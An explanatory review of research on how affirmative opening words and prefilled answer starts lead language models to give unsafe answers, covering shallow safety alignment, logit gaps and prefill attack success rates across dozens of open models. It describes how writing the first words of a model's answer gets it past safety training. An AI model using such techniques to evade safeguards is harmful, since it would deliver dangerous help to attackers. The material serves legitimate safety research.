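# Affirmative opening words and unsafe answers in language models, across languages

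## How a language model starts an answer

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text so far. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests. The first words of an answer usually show whether the model is refusing ("I'm sorry", "I can't") or agreeing to help with an affirmative opening ("Sure", "Yes", "Here is"). Because the model continues from its own first words, an affirmative opening could itself push the rest of the answer towards harmful help. Attackers rely on this when they write the first words of the model's answer themselves.

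It is hard to establish how much an affirmative opening contributes to an unsafe answer. A model that starts with "Yes" might have helped anyway, in which case the word reflects the model's compliance but doesn't cause it. Comparing languages adds another uncertainty, because a model may open with the equivalent of "Sure" more often in one language than in another, or such an opening may affect the rest of the answer more in that language.

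### Tokens and probabilities

The pieces are called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few bytes of a single character, and models cut some scripts into more and smaller tokens than others. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024) gives the usual formal definition, in which the probability of a whole sequence is a product (the vertical bar reads "given"):

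P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Because of the randomness, a model can refuse a request on one try and help with it on the next. It also can't take back a token it has written, so after writing "Sure" it can still decline, but only by continuing from that word.

### Where the answer begins

Training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, whichever is likelier given its training text. Developers then train it further on conversations to make an assistant. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used model library, stresses that both kinds of model continue a sequence of tokens. Users see separate messages in a chat window, but software turns the conversation into one long string, with control tokens to show who is speaking. In most formats, it also adds a marker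 at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The opening of an answer is the first few tokens after the marker.

An assistant that replies at once has little room to deliberate. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, argue that such a model must decide whether to refuse before it generates its first answer token. This is a little overstated, since the first token is partly a matter of chance and a model can still change course, but evidence from inside models broadly supports it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, and found that those at the last token of the prompt were already grouped by whether the model would accept or refuse. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025)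 likewise found that internal states predict several kinds of later behaviour before any output appears.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer, so the first words the user sees are not the first words the model wrote. Yamaguchi and colleagues generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, and five answers from each chain. In all four open models they studied, holding the chain fixed removed much of the variation between refusing and complying. In one of the models, the first sentence of reasoning could determine whether the model complied. For one harmful request, a first sentence in which the model set out to work the problem out for itself led to answers averaging 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. A nearly identical sentence, which noted that someone was asking, led to 0.00 in all fifteen runs. The team had picked requests where the reasoning decided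 the outcome, so this result may not be typical, but it shows that the opening words that decide whether a model complies can be in its reasoning rather than its answer.

### Refusals, and how researchers count unsafe answers

Safety training often fixes both the position and the wording of a refusal. The data-preparation instructions in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) require every response to a harmful request to begin with a clear refusal statement, and call for moving the statement to the front if it appears elsewhere. *SDialog* (2025), which presents a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, found this pattern in the first-token probabilities of Llama-3 8B Instruct, an assistant model from Meta. On harmful requests, the token "I", as in "I cannot", had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. Researchers call safety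 training that mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens "shallow safety alignment". Because refusals are so regular, software can estimate the chance of one without generating an answer. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a measure that does this by adding up the first-position probabilities of a list of refusal phrases.

The first token does not determine whether an answer is unsafe, since a reply can open with an apology and go on to help, or open with "Yes" and give nothing usable. Unsafe compliance means an answer that gives the harmful help requested, so a judge has to read the whole text to identify it. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) states a rule for its 296 harmful requests: a refusal sentence does not cancel help given elsewhere in the answer. Some answers there counted as neither refusal nor compliance, for instance because they collapsed into repetition,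 so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% does not give the unsafe rate.

The common summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a given test that receive an unsafe answer, as scored by a stated judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the figure counts requests that received an unsafe answer, not attempts that succeeded. The number of attempts can therefore largely determine the result. They re-examined a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% based on the best of 392 answers per request, while a rival scored 31% based on a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of an unsafe answer on one try has a 98% chance of at least one over 392 tries.

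Judge errors also distort the measured unsafe rate. Let α be the true unsafe rate, t the share of unsafe answers the judge correctly flags and f the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is t·α + f·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that are both unsafe half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of answers from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, their measured rates are 60% and 46%. A judge that handles Hindi less well than English could create a gap between languages in the same way.

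### Writing the first words for the model

Because a model only continues a sequence, someone else can write the start of its answer. In this technique, called prefill, software puts the chosen words directly after the marker and the model continues from there. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) describes prefill as overriding the first k steps of generation, so that the user fixes tokens 1 to k and the model draws token k + 1 from its usual distribution given the request and those k tokens. Prefill changes neither the request nor the model's weights.

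Most uses of prefilling are routine. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for programmers, recommended starting the answer with an opening brace so that the model would go straight to structured data in JSON format. It also suggested a character's name in brackets, which could keep the model in a role. Groq's *Assistant Message Prefilling* lists much the same purposes for the models Groq serves. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a benchmarking tool, shows how to place "The answer is:" at the start of the model's answer so that the software can score the reply. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide, adds continuing interrupted answers and, more relevant here, avoiding unnecessary refusals, which researchers call over-refusal.

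Anthropic no longer accepts requests that prefill the final answer on its models from Claude 4.6 onward, and returns an error instead. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can still prefill the answer. According to Hugging Face, prefilling a reasoning model's answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot continue reasoning inside it. An experimenter who does this changes the opening and cuts off the reasoning at the same time, and either change could contribute to an unsafe answer.

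A fair measurement should not count the prefilled words as part of the harm, and it should allow as many tries without prefill as with it. Struppek and colleagues show their judges the original request and the generated text but not the prefill. They also query each model 115 times per request without prefill, to match the 23 prefill strategies with five variants each.

### Two questions in one number

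Let x be the request, c the opening and y the rest of the answer. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of an answer like this:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

The first factor is how likely the model is to open with c. The second is how likely each continuation is after c. Prefilling sets c by hand, so it measures only the second factor.

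An opening can greatly improve a model's answers even when the model is very unlikely to produce it. Wang and colleagues worked mainly on mathematics, with a base model called Olmo-3-7B. The model answered 74.9% of a standard set of problems correctly when given "Okay" as its first token, compared with 42% when given no opening. Yet "Okay" ranked 542nd on average among the model's likely first tokens, so the model would almost never have started that way on its own. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, mostly changed how likely the model was to produce a helpful opening. It raised the probability of a similar, more natural opening from 0.14 to 0.65, while the model's predictions further into the answer changed little.

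For safety one can sort openings into affirmative ones and all others. Let a be the share of answers with an affirmative opening, u1 the unsafe rate among those answers, and u0 the unsafe rate among the rest. The overall unsafe rate is then

a·u1 + (1 − a)·u0

Here is an invented example, with the same harmful requests put to one model in three languages.

| Language (invented) | a | u1 | u0 | Unsafe after an affirmative opening | Unsafe after any other opening | Overall unsafe rate |
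|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1.6% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 8.0% | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| C | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.075 | 1.6% | 7.4% | 9.0% |

The two middle percentages are shares of all answers, so they add up to the overall rate, apart from rounding. Judged by the overall rate alone, B and C are equally unsafe. In B the model opens affirmatively five times as often as in A, which accounts for the whole difference between their overall rates. In C it opens affirmatively no more often than in A, and the extra unsafe answers begin some other way, so a defence aimed at the word "Yes" would not help there.

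### An opening that predicts and an opening that causes

Even in language B, we cannot tell from a, u1 and u0 whether affirmative openings caused the unsafe answers, because these values would be the same either way. Suppose a developer blocks every affirmative opening there. If the openings were the cause, the replies that would have started with one would be unsafe 1% of the time, like the others, and the overall rate would drop from 8.9% to 1%. But the model may have said "Yes" only where it had already misclassified a request as harmless. It would then give the same help without the "Yes", and the rate would stay at 8.9%.

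Models do sometimes misjudge harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that harmful requests a model went on to answer already registered as less harmful in its activations than those it refused. Unsafe answers can also occur without this misjudgement, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that some attacks weaken the internal signal for refusal but leave the signal for harm in place. In either case, a cause that precedes the opening words can produce both the "Yes" and the unsafe text after it.

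There is also a good theoretical reason to expect that an opening can cause what follows. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates it with a game in which one box holds a prize and another a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the true chance is one half. The error occurs because the model treats its own choice as if the expert had made it. The error disappears if the model is given the prize's location, because the choice then adds no information.

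Something similar may hold for "Sure". People who write "Sure, here is how" have usually decided that the request is acceptable. A model that has learned this pattern would follow "Sure" with the kind of text that follows an acceptable request, even if the word came up by chance or an attacker supplied it. The strength of this effect should depend on how obviously harmful the request is. This is an argument by analogy, and experiments are needed to test it.

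An experiment on the effect of opening words holds the request fixed and changes the opening. Comparing u1 with u0 in ordinary answers does not do this, because the answers that begin with "Yes" mostly respond to different requests from those that do not. Wang and colleagues first found that 50% of Olmo-3-7B's correct answers began with the token for a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. This could have meant only that the model starts easy problems this way, so they prefilled that token followed by "Okay" on every problem. Accuracy rose from 42% to 78%.

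Prefill experiments can also be less informative about openings that a model rarely writes itself. For a given request and string of tokens, the model computes the same continuation probabilities no matter who wrote the string, so a supplied opening is a fair stand-in for one that the model often writes. But a safety-trained model may hardly ever begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", and it may treat a supplied "Sure" as text it did not write. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models with assistant training recognise and react to their own generations, and *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on whether they can tell inserted text from their own. Even if a prefilled "Sure" produced an unsafe answer every time, that opening could account for almost none of the unsafe answers in ordinary use if the model wrote it only once in ten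 thousand tries.

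## Why safety training acts mostly on the first words

Safety training makes a model unlikely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", but it may change little else. This idea is called shallow safety alignment. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named it and introduced the standard ways to measure it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, although other researchers had already noticed similar patterns and attackers had exploited them.

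### From uniform refusals to a shortcut

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few words. Qi and colleagues tested models on the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

A base model also tends to stay safe if its answer starts with a refusal. The team started answers from the base versions of both models with refusals and had GPT-4 judge them. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

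| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A few words of refusal made the base models almost as safe as the assistant versions, which gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time with no supplied opening. This makes sense because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to help. Because only the opening changed, the test is good evidence that a refusing opening causes safer answers in base models, but it doesn't show what an affirmative opening does in an assistant.

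Safety training could therefore take a shortcut and change only the first few tokens. To find out whether real assistants had done this, Qi and colleagues compared each assistant with its base model at every position in an answer, using a measure called the KL divergence. Take a request and the first k − 1 tokens of some answer to it. Let p_A(v) and p_B(v) be the probabilities that the assistant and the base model then give to token v at position k. The divergence at that position is

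D(k) = Σ p_A(v) · ln( p_A(v) / p_B(v) )

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. Suppose the only possible tokens are "I" and "Here", the assistant gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence is then about 2.65.

The team measured this on harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated for the 330 instructions. At position 50, for example, both models predicted the next token from the same 49 tokens of harmful text. In both the Llama and the Gemma family, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the assistant predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete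 Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later.

Further training on harmful examples also seems to undo safety training mainly at the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such examples, its predictions changed most at those tokens, and six training steps raised its unsafe rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. In the published version, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) add that shallow alignment explains several weaknesses of safety training, but not all of them.

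### Where the training signal goes

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train assistants. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, and people don't naturally write examples that start giving harmful help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model is rewarded for answers it generates. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, training has little chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

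Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain this mathematically for training on example refusals. Each training step raises the probability of the example's next token. If the model gives that token probability p, the training loss is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is p − 1. The size of this derivative determines how strongly the step raises the logit, and it is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 but only 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. A base model may be unlikely to start an answer with "I cannot", but after those words it is likely to continue with "fulfill your request". Most of the learning then happens on the first words.

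Lyu and colleagues checked the premise on 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions for both kinds of response. Their theorem assumes that every later token has a probability above 1 − ε, and shows that the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is then smaller than C·√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the model's weights affect its logits. This bound is only useful when the probabilities are close to 1, but the measured ones levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which does not guarantee a small gradient. The measurements do support the weaker claim that later tokens receive less of the training signal than early ones, which is enough for shallow alignment.

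Bach and colleagues propose a further reason. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that process them receive training signal from many positions, while the last tokens affect only their own predictions. This would apply to training on any text, so it can't explain why safety training in particular would be shallow.

Reinforcement learning needs a different analysis, because the reward depends on the whole answer. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, defines h_t as the expected harm of the finished answer given its first t tokens. Training can favour one token over another at position t only if the choice changes h_t. Young measures this with the "harm information" at each position, the average squared change in expected harm when the token there becomes known:

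I_t = E[(h_t − h_{t−1})²]

Suppose a model is equally likely to open with "I", after which the expected harm is 0.01, or with "Sure", after which it is 0.81. Before the first token, the expected harm is 0.41. Either opening changes it by 0.40, so I₁ is 0.40², or 0.16. If no choice of fiftieth token changes the expected harm, I₅₀ is zero and training does not favour any token there. Young calls the last position that can change the expected harm the "harm horizon" and proves that the training signal beyond it is exactly zero, so more data or better optimisation would not make the alignment any deeper. For a small penalty on harm, Young finds that the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to I_t, which would reproduce the curve that Qi and colleagues measured.

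The result assumes that the opening words determine whether an answer is harmful, which isn't always true. If a model sometimes apologises and then helps during training, later tokens also change the expected harm, so they receive some training signal. How shallow the safety training is therefore depends on the answers the model gives while it is learning.

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with set probabilities. Each state is the text so far, and training shifts the probabilities towards staying in a state of refusal. They calculate how much training is needed to make leaving that state unlikely. In one example, 65 steps bring the chance below 1%. But they assume how training changes the probabilities, so their calculation doesn't explain why real training would be shallow. They also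 assume that a model never leaves a refusal once it has begun, whereas Lyu and colleagues found that, under attack, a refusal can give way to a harmful answer even many tokens in. Lyu and colleagues therefore consider greater depth insufficient as an aim, and argue that models should learn to recover wherever in an answer harmful text begins.

Shallow alignment is a common result of standard training, but it isn't inevitable. If it comes from the training objective and the examples, different training should change it, and later experiments confirm this. Qi and colleagues obtained deeper alignment by training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training schedule with ordinary direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It measured how strongly each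 method suppressed the tokens of 200 rejected answers. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 with the ordinary method and 9.0 with the staged one.

### The refusal-affirmation gap

Since training acts so strongly on the first token, a single number can capture much of its effect. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, define the refusal-affirmation gap at the first position of the answer:

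gap = ℓ_refuse − ℓ_affirm

The gap is ℓ_refuse − ℓ_affirm, where ℓ_refuse is the highest logit among a list of refusing first tokens, such as "Sorry", and ℓ_affirm is the highest among a list of affirming ones, such as "Certainly". A model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. This sum cancels when we compare two tokens, so the top refusing token is e^gap times as likely as the top affirming one. A gap of 3 makes the refusing token about 20 times as likely, a gap of 0 makes the two equally likely, and a gap of −3 makes the affirming token about 20 times as likely.

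These odds compare only two tokens, and the model may open with neither. They also depend on the sampling temperature, a number that every logit is divided by before the conversion. At a temperature of 0.5, a gap of 3 has the effect of a gap of 6, and the odds rise to about 400 to 1.

Li and Liu measured the gap on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, using base and assistant versions of three small models. The table gives the median gaps and the corresponding odds at a temperature of 1.

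| Model | Base | Assistant | Odds of refusing to affirming token, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | about 4.5 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | about 330,000 to 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.4 | +14.8 | about 2.7 million to 1 |

In every model family, the assistant had a wider gap than its base model on at least 97.5% of the requests. When Li and Liu always chose the most likely first token, that token was on the refusal list for 92.1% to 98.8% of requests. Most of the remaining answers began with longer preambles that the method doesn't cover.

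The gap reflects how likely an affirmative opening is, not what the model would write after one. Li and Liu therefore describe it as a measure of the first-token margin, not of a model's overall safety. It does help show where spontaneous affirmative openings could lead to unsafe answers. On a typical AdvBench request, the Llama assistant would almost never write one, so they could cause very few of its unsafe answers. The Qwen assistant might write one fairly often. Comparing languages this way would require suitable lists of first tokens in each language, because a poor list could make a gap look smaller or larger than it is.

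### Whether training changed anything deeper

Training can change a model's behaviour late in an answer even when the KL divergence there is low. Suppose that at each position in a harmful answer, a base model has a 0.1% chance of breaking off to refuse and the assistant has a 2% chance, and that their predictions otherwise agree. The divergence at each position is only about 0.04, less than a tenth of the value Bach and colleagues measured late in answers. Yet within 50 tokens, the assistant would break off 64% of the time and the base model 5%.

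A high divergence can also have little to do with safety. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens to which a base model gave a higher probability than the assistant did, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Young adds that a model uses the same weights at every position, so training that targets the first tokens will alter later predictions as a side effect. Young therefore recommends also measuring how likely a model is to start refusing at different points in a harmful answer, which is a much more direct measure of safety.

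Another way to test for deeper changes is to retrain only a small part of a model. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) took Llama-2 base models and retrained only the final layer, which converts internal activations into logits, to match the predictions of the assistant versions. On AdvBench, this cut the share of unsafe answers from 66% to 0% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 80% to 0% in the 13-billion-parameter one, the same as in the full assistants. In mathematics, the smaller model closed only part of the gap, going from 3.7% to 14% correct, compared with 23% for its assistant version.

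A small change is enough to make a model refuse plain harmful requests, but Llama-2's own safety training may have changed the model more. The retrained models matched the assistants closely for roughly the first ten tokens and less closely after that, which suggests that the original training also had deeper effects. Changing the final layer is also "shallow" in a different sense from changing mainly the first words, because the new layer acts on every token in the answer.

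*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) disabled the neurons that a model relied on most for reasoning and found almost no effect on its safety behaviour. The paper takes this as evidence that refusals are superficial. However, the safety task was much easier than the reasoning task, and disabling neurons may reduce performance less on an easier task.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that information about harm remains available far into an unsafe answer. They started models' answers with long stretches of harmful text. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused at most 1.3% of the time on each of four sets of requests. The team then inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. Using the activations at that marker, a simple classifier distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy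 across many families of models. Activations at ordinary answer tokens separated them less well. Models often refused when they continued from the inserted marker. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the marker, but over 95% of the time with it, even after 500.

These results are compatible with shallow alignment. A base model can probably also tell harmful text from harmless text, so the classifier's success doesn't show that safety training created the signal. The inserted marker also puts the model back at the start of an answer, where it learned to refuse. But the experiment is evidence against the idea that a model continues a harmful answer because it no longer detects the harm. The model still has this information but makes little use of it while continuing the text.

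### Models that reason before answering

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examines when four open reasoning models settle on refusing or complying. A classifier using only the activations at the first reasoning token predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The token's text was almost useless for prediction, so differences in the first word can't explain most of the differences in outcome.

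Ri and colleagues also cut off chains of reasoning after 20% of their length and generated eight final answers from each. They scored disagreement among the answers from 0, if all eight had the same outcome, to 1, if they split evenly. The average score was below 0.2, so the decision comes early. But a fifth of a chain of reasoning can be hundreds of tokens, far more than the few that Qi and colleagues had in mind.

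Reasoning seems to matter more for some requests and models than for others. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests for which the reasoning decided the outcome. On these requests, GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules, settled on an outcome more gradually than the model whose first sentence could be decisive. Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. The two findings are compatible if most requests are clear-cut.

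The end of the reasoning can also be a weak point. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked a refusal score through the reasoning of several models. The score was similar to that of well-aligned ordinary assistants during the intermediate steps, but dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. A model can thus identify a request as harmful in its reasoning and still help.

Training can also move the decision away from the first words. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has a model write an assessment before it commits to a decision. The divergence produced by training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision made replies safer or less safe, depending on the new decision, so the reply still depended on a short piece of text, but one that came later. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that divergence stays high throughout a reasoning model's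 responses to safety prompts and low on general prompts. High divergence alone doesn't show that the model would recover from a harmful start, as Young's analysis implies.

Direct tests of behaviour are more informative. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B the start of its response to each AdvBench request. The model then answered 35.2% of the requests unsafely in its fast-thinking mode and none in its slow-thinking mode.

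## Experiments that write the start of the answer for the model

A prefill experiment puts the same harmful request to a model with and without a supplied opening, then compares how often the answers are unsafe. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) defines the effect of an opening c on a request x as a difference:

effect = P(comply | x, c) − P(comply | x)

If a model complies with 5% of requests on its own and with 80% after the opening is written for it, the effect is 75 percentage points. In an ordinary language model, this difference can't come from a change in how the model processes the request, because the opening comes after the request and the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point.

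An answer without a refusal isn't always unsafe. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of prefill in small open models, therefore generated full answers to check that those without a refusal gave coherent, harmful help.

### An early test on Llama-2 and Vicuna

In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) put 485 harmful requests to two families of open assistants. They compared three conditions: no opening, an affirmative sentence restating the request, and a similar sentence followed by the first few words of the requested content. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful. Llama Guard is a model trained to classify harmful text.

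| Model and judge | No opening | Assent that restates the request | Assent plus the start of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, human rater | 0.4 | 35.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-2 7B, Llama Guard | 0.0 | about 20 | 66.2 |
| Llama-2 13B, Llama Guard | 0.0 | 22.9 | 51.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, Llama Guard | 6.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Vicuna 13B, Llama Guard | 1.2 | 85.0 | 85.8 |

In Vicuna, the affirmative sentence produced almost the whole effect, and adding the start of the content made no measurable difference. In Llama-2 7B, adding the first few words of the content raised the rate from 35% to 91%, according to the human rater. Even in 2023, the effect of the affirmative sentence depended heavily on the model.

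The experiment also shows that a judge's error rate can differ between answers with and without a prefilled opening, which distorts the measured effect of the opening. For the strongest openings on Llama-2 7B, Vega and colleagues compared Llama Guard's verdicts with those of a human rater from their team. Their figures imply that Llama Guard flagged 66% of the answers the rater considered harmful and 68% of those the rater considered safe, so its verdicts did not help distinguish the two. The second percentage is imprecise because the rater considered only about 9% of these answers safe. With no opening, Llama Guard flagged no answers.

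The rater counted an answer as harmful even if the model backed out after giving some harmful content. Some of these answers contained only general or incorrect information, so they were unsafe but of little use to an attacker.

### Fifty models and 23 kinds of opening

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published a far larger experiment on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All are unambiguously harmful, so a model that helps can't be excused on the grounds that it read the request as harmless.

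The team used 23 kinds of opening. Some simply agreed to the request, some restated it or began the content, and others used different methods, such as claiming authority. Each kind had five versions per request, so the team compared 115 tries with an opening to 115 without one.

Two models judged the answers. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, from OpenAI, rated from 0 to 5 how much each answer would help with the harmful request, and the team set the threshold for an unsafe answer at 4. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, classified each answer as harmful or not. In the main results, an answer counts as unsafe only if both models judged it unsafe, which should make the results conservative.

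Struppek and colleagues report two success rates:

- The any-strategy rate is the share of requests for which at least one of the 115 openings led to an unsafe answer.
- The best-strategy rate considers one kind of opening at a time. It takes the share of requests for which at least one of the five versions worked, and reports the highest share among the 23 kinds.

Both rates are higher than the rate for one fixed opening because they count the best of several tries. If each try had an independent 2% chance of producing an unsafe answer, five tries would produce at least one for about 10% of requests, and 115 tries would for about 90%. The best-strategy rate is raised further because the best strategy is chosen after the results are known.

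Giving the model 115 tries in each condition equalizes the number of tries but not their variety. Without an opening, the model answers an identical prompt 115 times. If it refuses that prompt almost every time, more repetitions add little, whereas 115 different openings provide many chances for one to produce an unsafe answer. Part of the difference in any-strategy rates may therefore come simply from varying the text. A control with 115 harmless rewordings of each request would help to separate this effect from that of the openings themselves. The best-strategy rate is less affected because it uses only five versions of one kind of opening.

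### Results by family, size and reasoning

Supplying an opening made unsafe answers more common in every family of models. The table shows results on ClearHarm as percentages of requests. For the "best five tries" column, the team divided the 115 tries without an opening into 23 groups of five and reported the group with the highest rate.

| Model | No opening, best five tries | Best-strategy rate | No opening, all 115 tries | Any-strategy rate |
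|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 87.2 | 7.3 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.6 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 16.2 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 91.6 | 8.9 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5 | 91.1 | 67.0 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1 | 88.3 | 81.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening placed in its reasoning | 0.6 | 17.3 | 0.6 | 25.1 |
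| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 14.5 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 100 |

The any-strategy rate is close to 100% for most of these models, so it hardly distinguishes between them. It is even less informative for base models. Qwen3-Base 14B gave an unsafe answer to 92% of the requests within 115 tries without any opening, which left little room for an increase. But its rate for five tries rose from 34% to 89% with the best kind of opening. A base model has had no safety training to get around, so some of this effect probably comes from keeping the model on topic when it might otherwise drift into other kinds of text. The same could happen to a lesser extent in assistants.

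The results were similar on StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 harmful requests, but the rates without an opening could be very different. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one unsafe answer to 22% of StrongREJECT requests without an opening, compared with 83% on ClearHarm. With openings, its any-strategy rate on StrongREJECT was 90%.

Larger models were no harder to steer. The clearest comparison is within the Qwen3 family, with the reasoning stage skipped:

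| Qwen3 model | No opening, all 115 tries | Any-strategy rate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 68.7 | 90.5 | 21.8 |
| 4B | 15.6 | 94.4 | 78.8 |
| 14B | 7.8 | 96.1 | 88.3 |
| 32B | 8.9 | 96.6 | 87.7 |

The larger models refused direct requests much more reliably, but this advantage disappeared when the experimenters wrote the start of the answer. In the newer Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the any-strategy rate rose with size, from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion. The Llama-2 results from 2023 show the opposite trend, but they cover only two sizes and rely on Llama Guard.

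For most reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues placed the opening at the start of the reasoning. In a typical successful case, the reasoning contained detailed harmful content, but the final answer was a refusal. The team counted such cases as unsafe, which is sensible when users can read the reasoning. However, counting them this way means the results provide little evidence about what happens when "Sure" begins the answer itself.

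Qwen3-Next Thinking looks much more robust than its Instruct counterpart only when both judges are required to agree. With GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone, its best-strategy rate is 88%, compared with 89% for the Instruct model. With Qwen3Guard alone, the rates are 97% and 99%. The judges must often have flagged different answers, possibly because they treated harmful reasoning followed by a refusal differently. It is hard to tell how much protection the reasoning gave until someone checks those answers by hand.

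The GPT-OSS results are more informative because they separate the effect of the opening from that of removing the reasoning. With no opening, leaving the reasoning empty raised the rate for five tries from 0.6% to 14.5%. Adding the best kind of opening raised it to 90.5%. When the opening was placed at the start of the reasoning, the rate reached only 17.3%. So the opening accounted for most of the increase, but only when the model couldn't reason after it. This fits the idea that reasoning gives a model a chance to recover, although the opening's position also differed between the two conditions.

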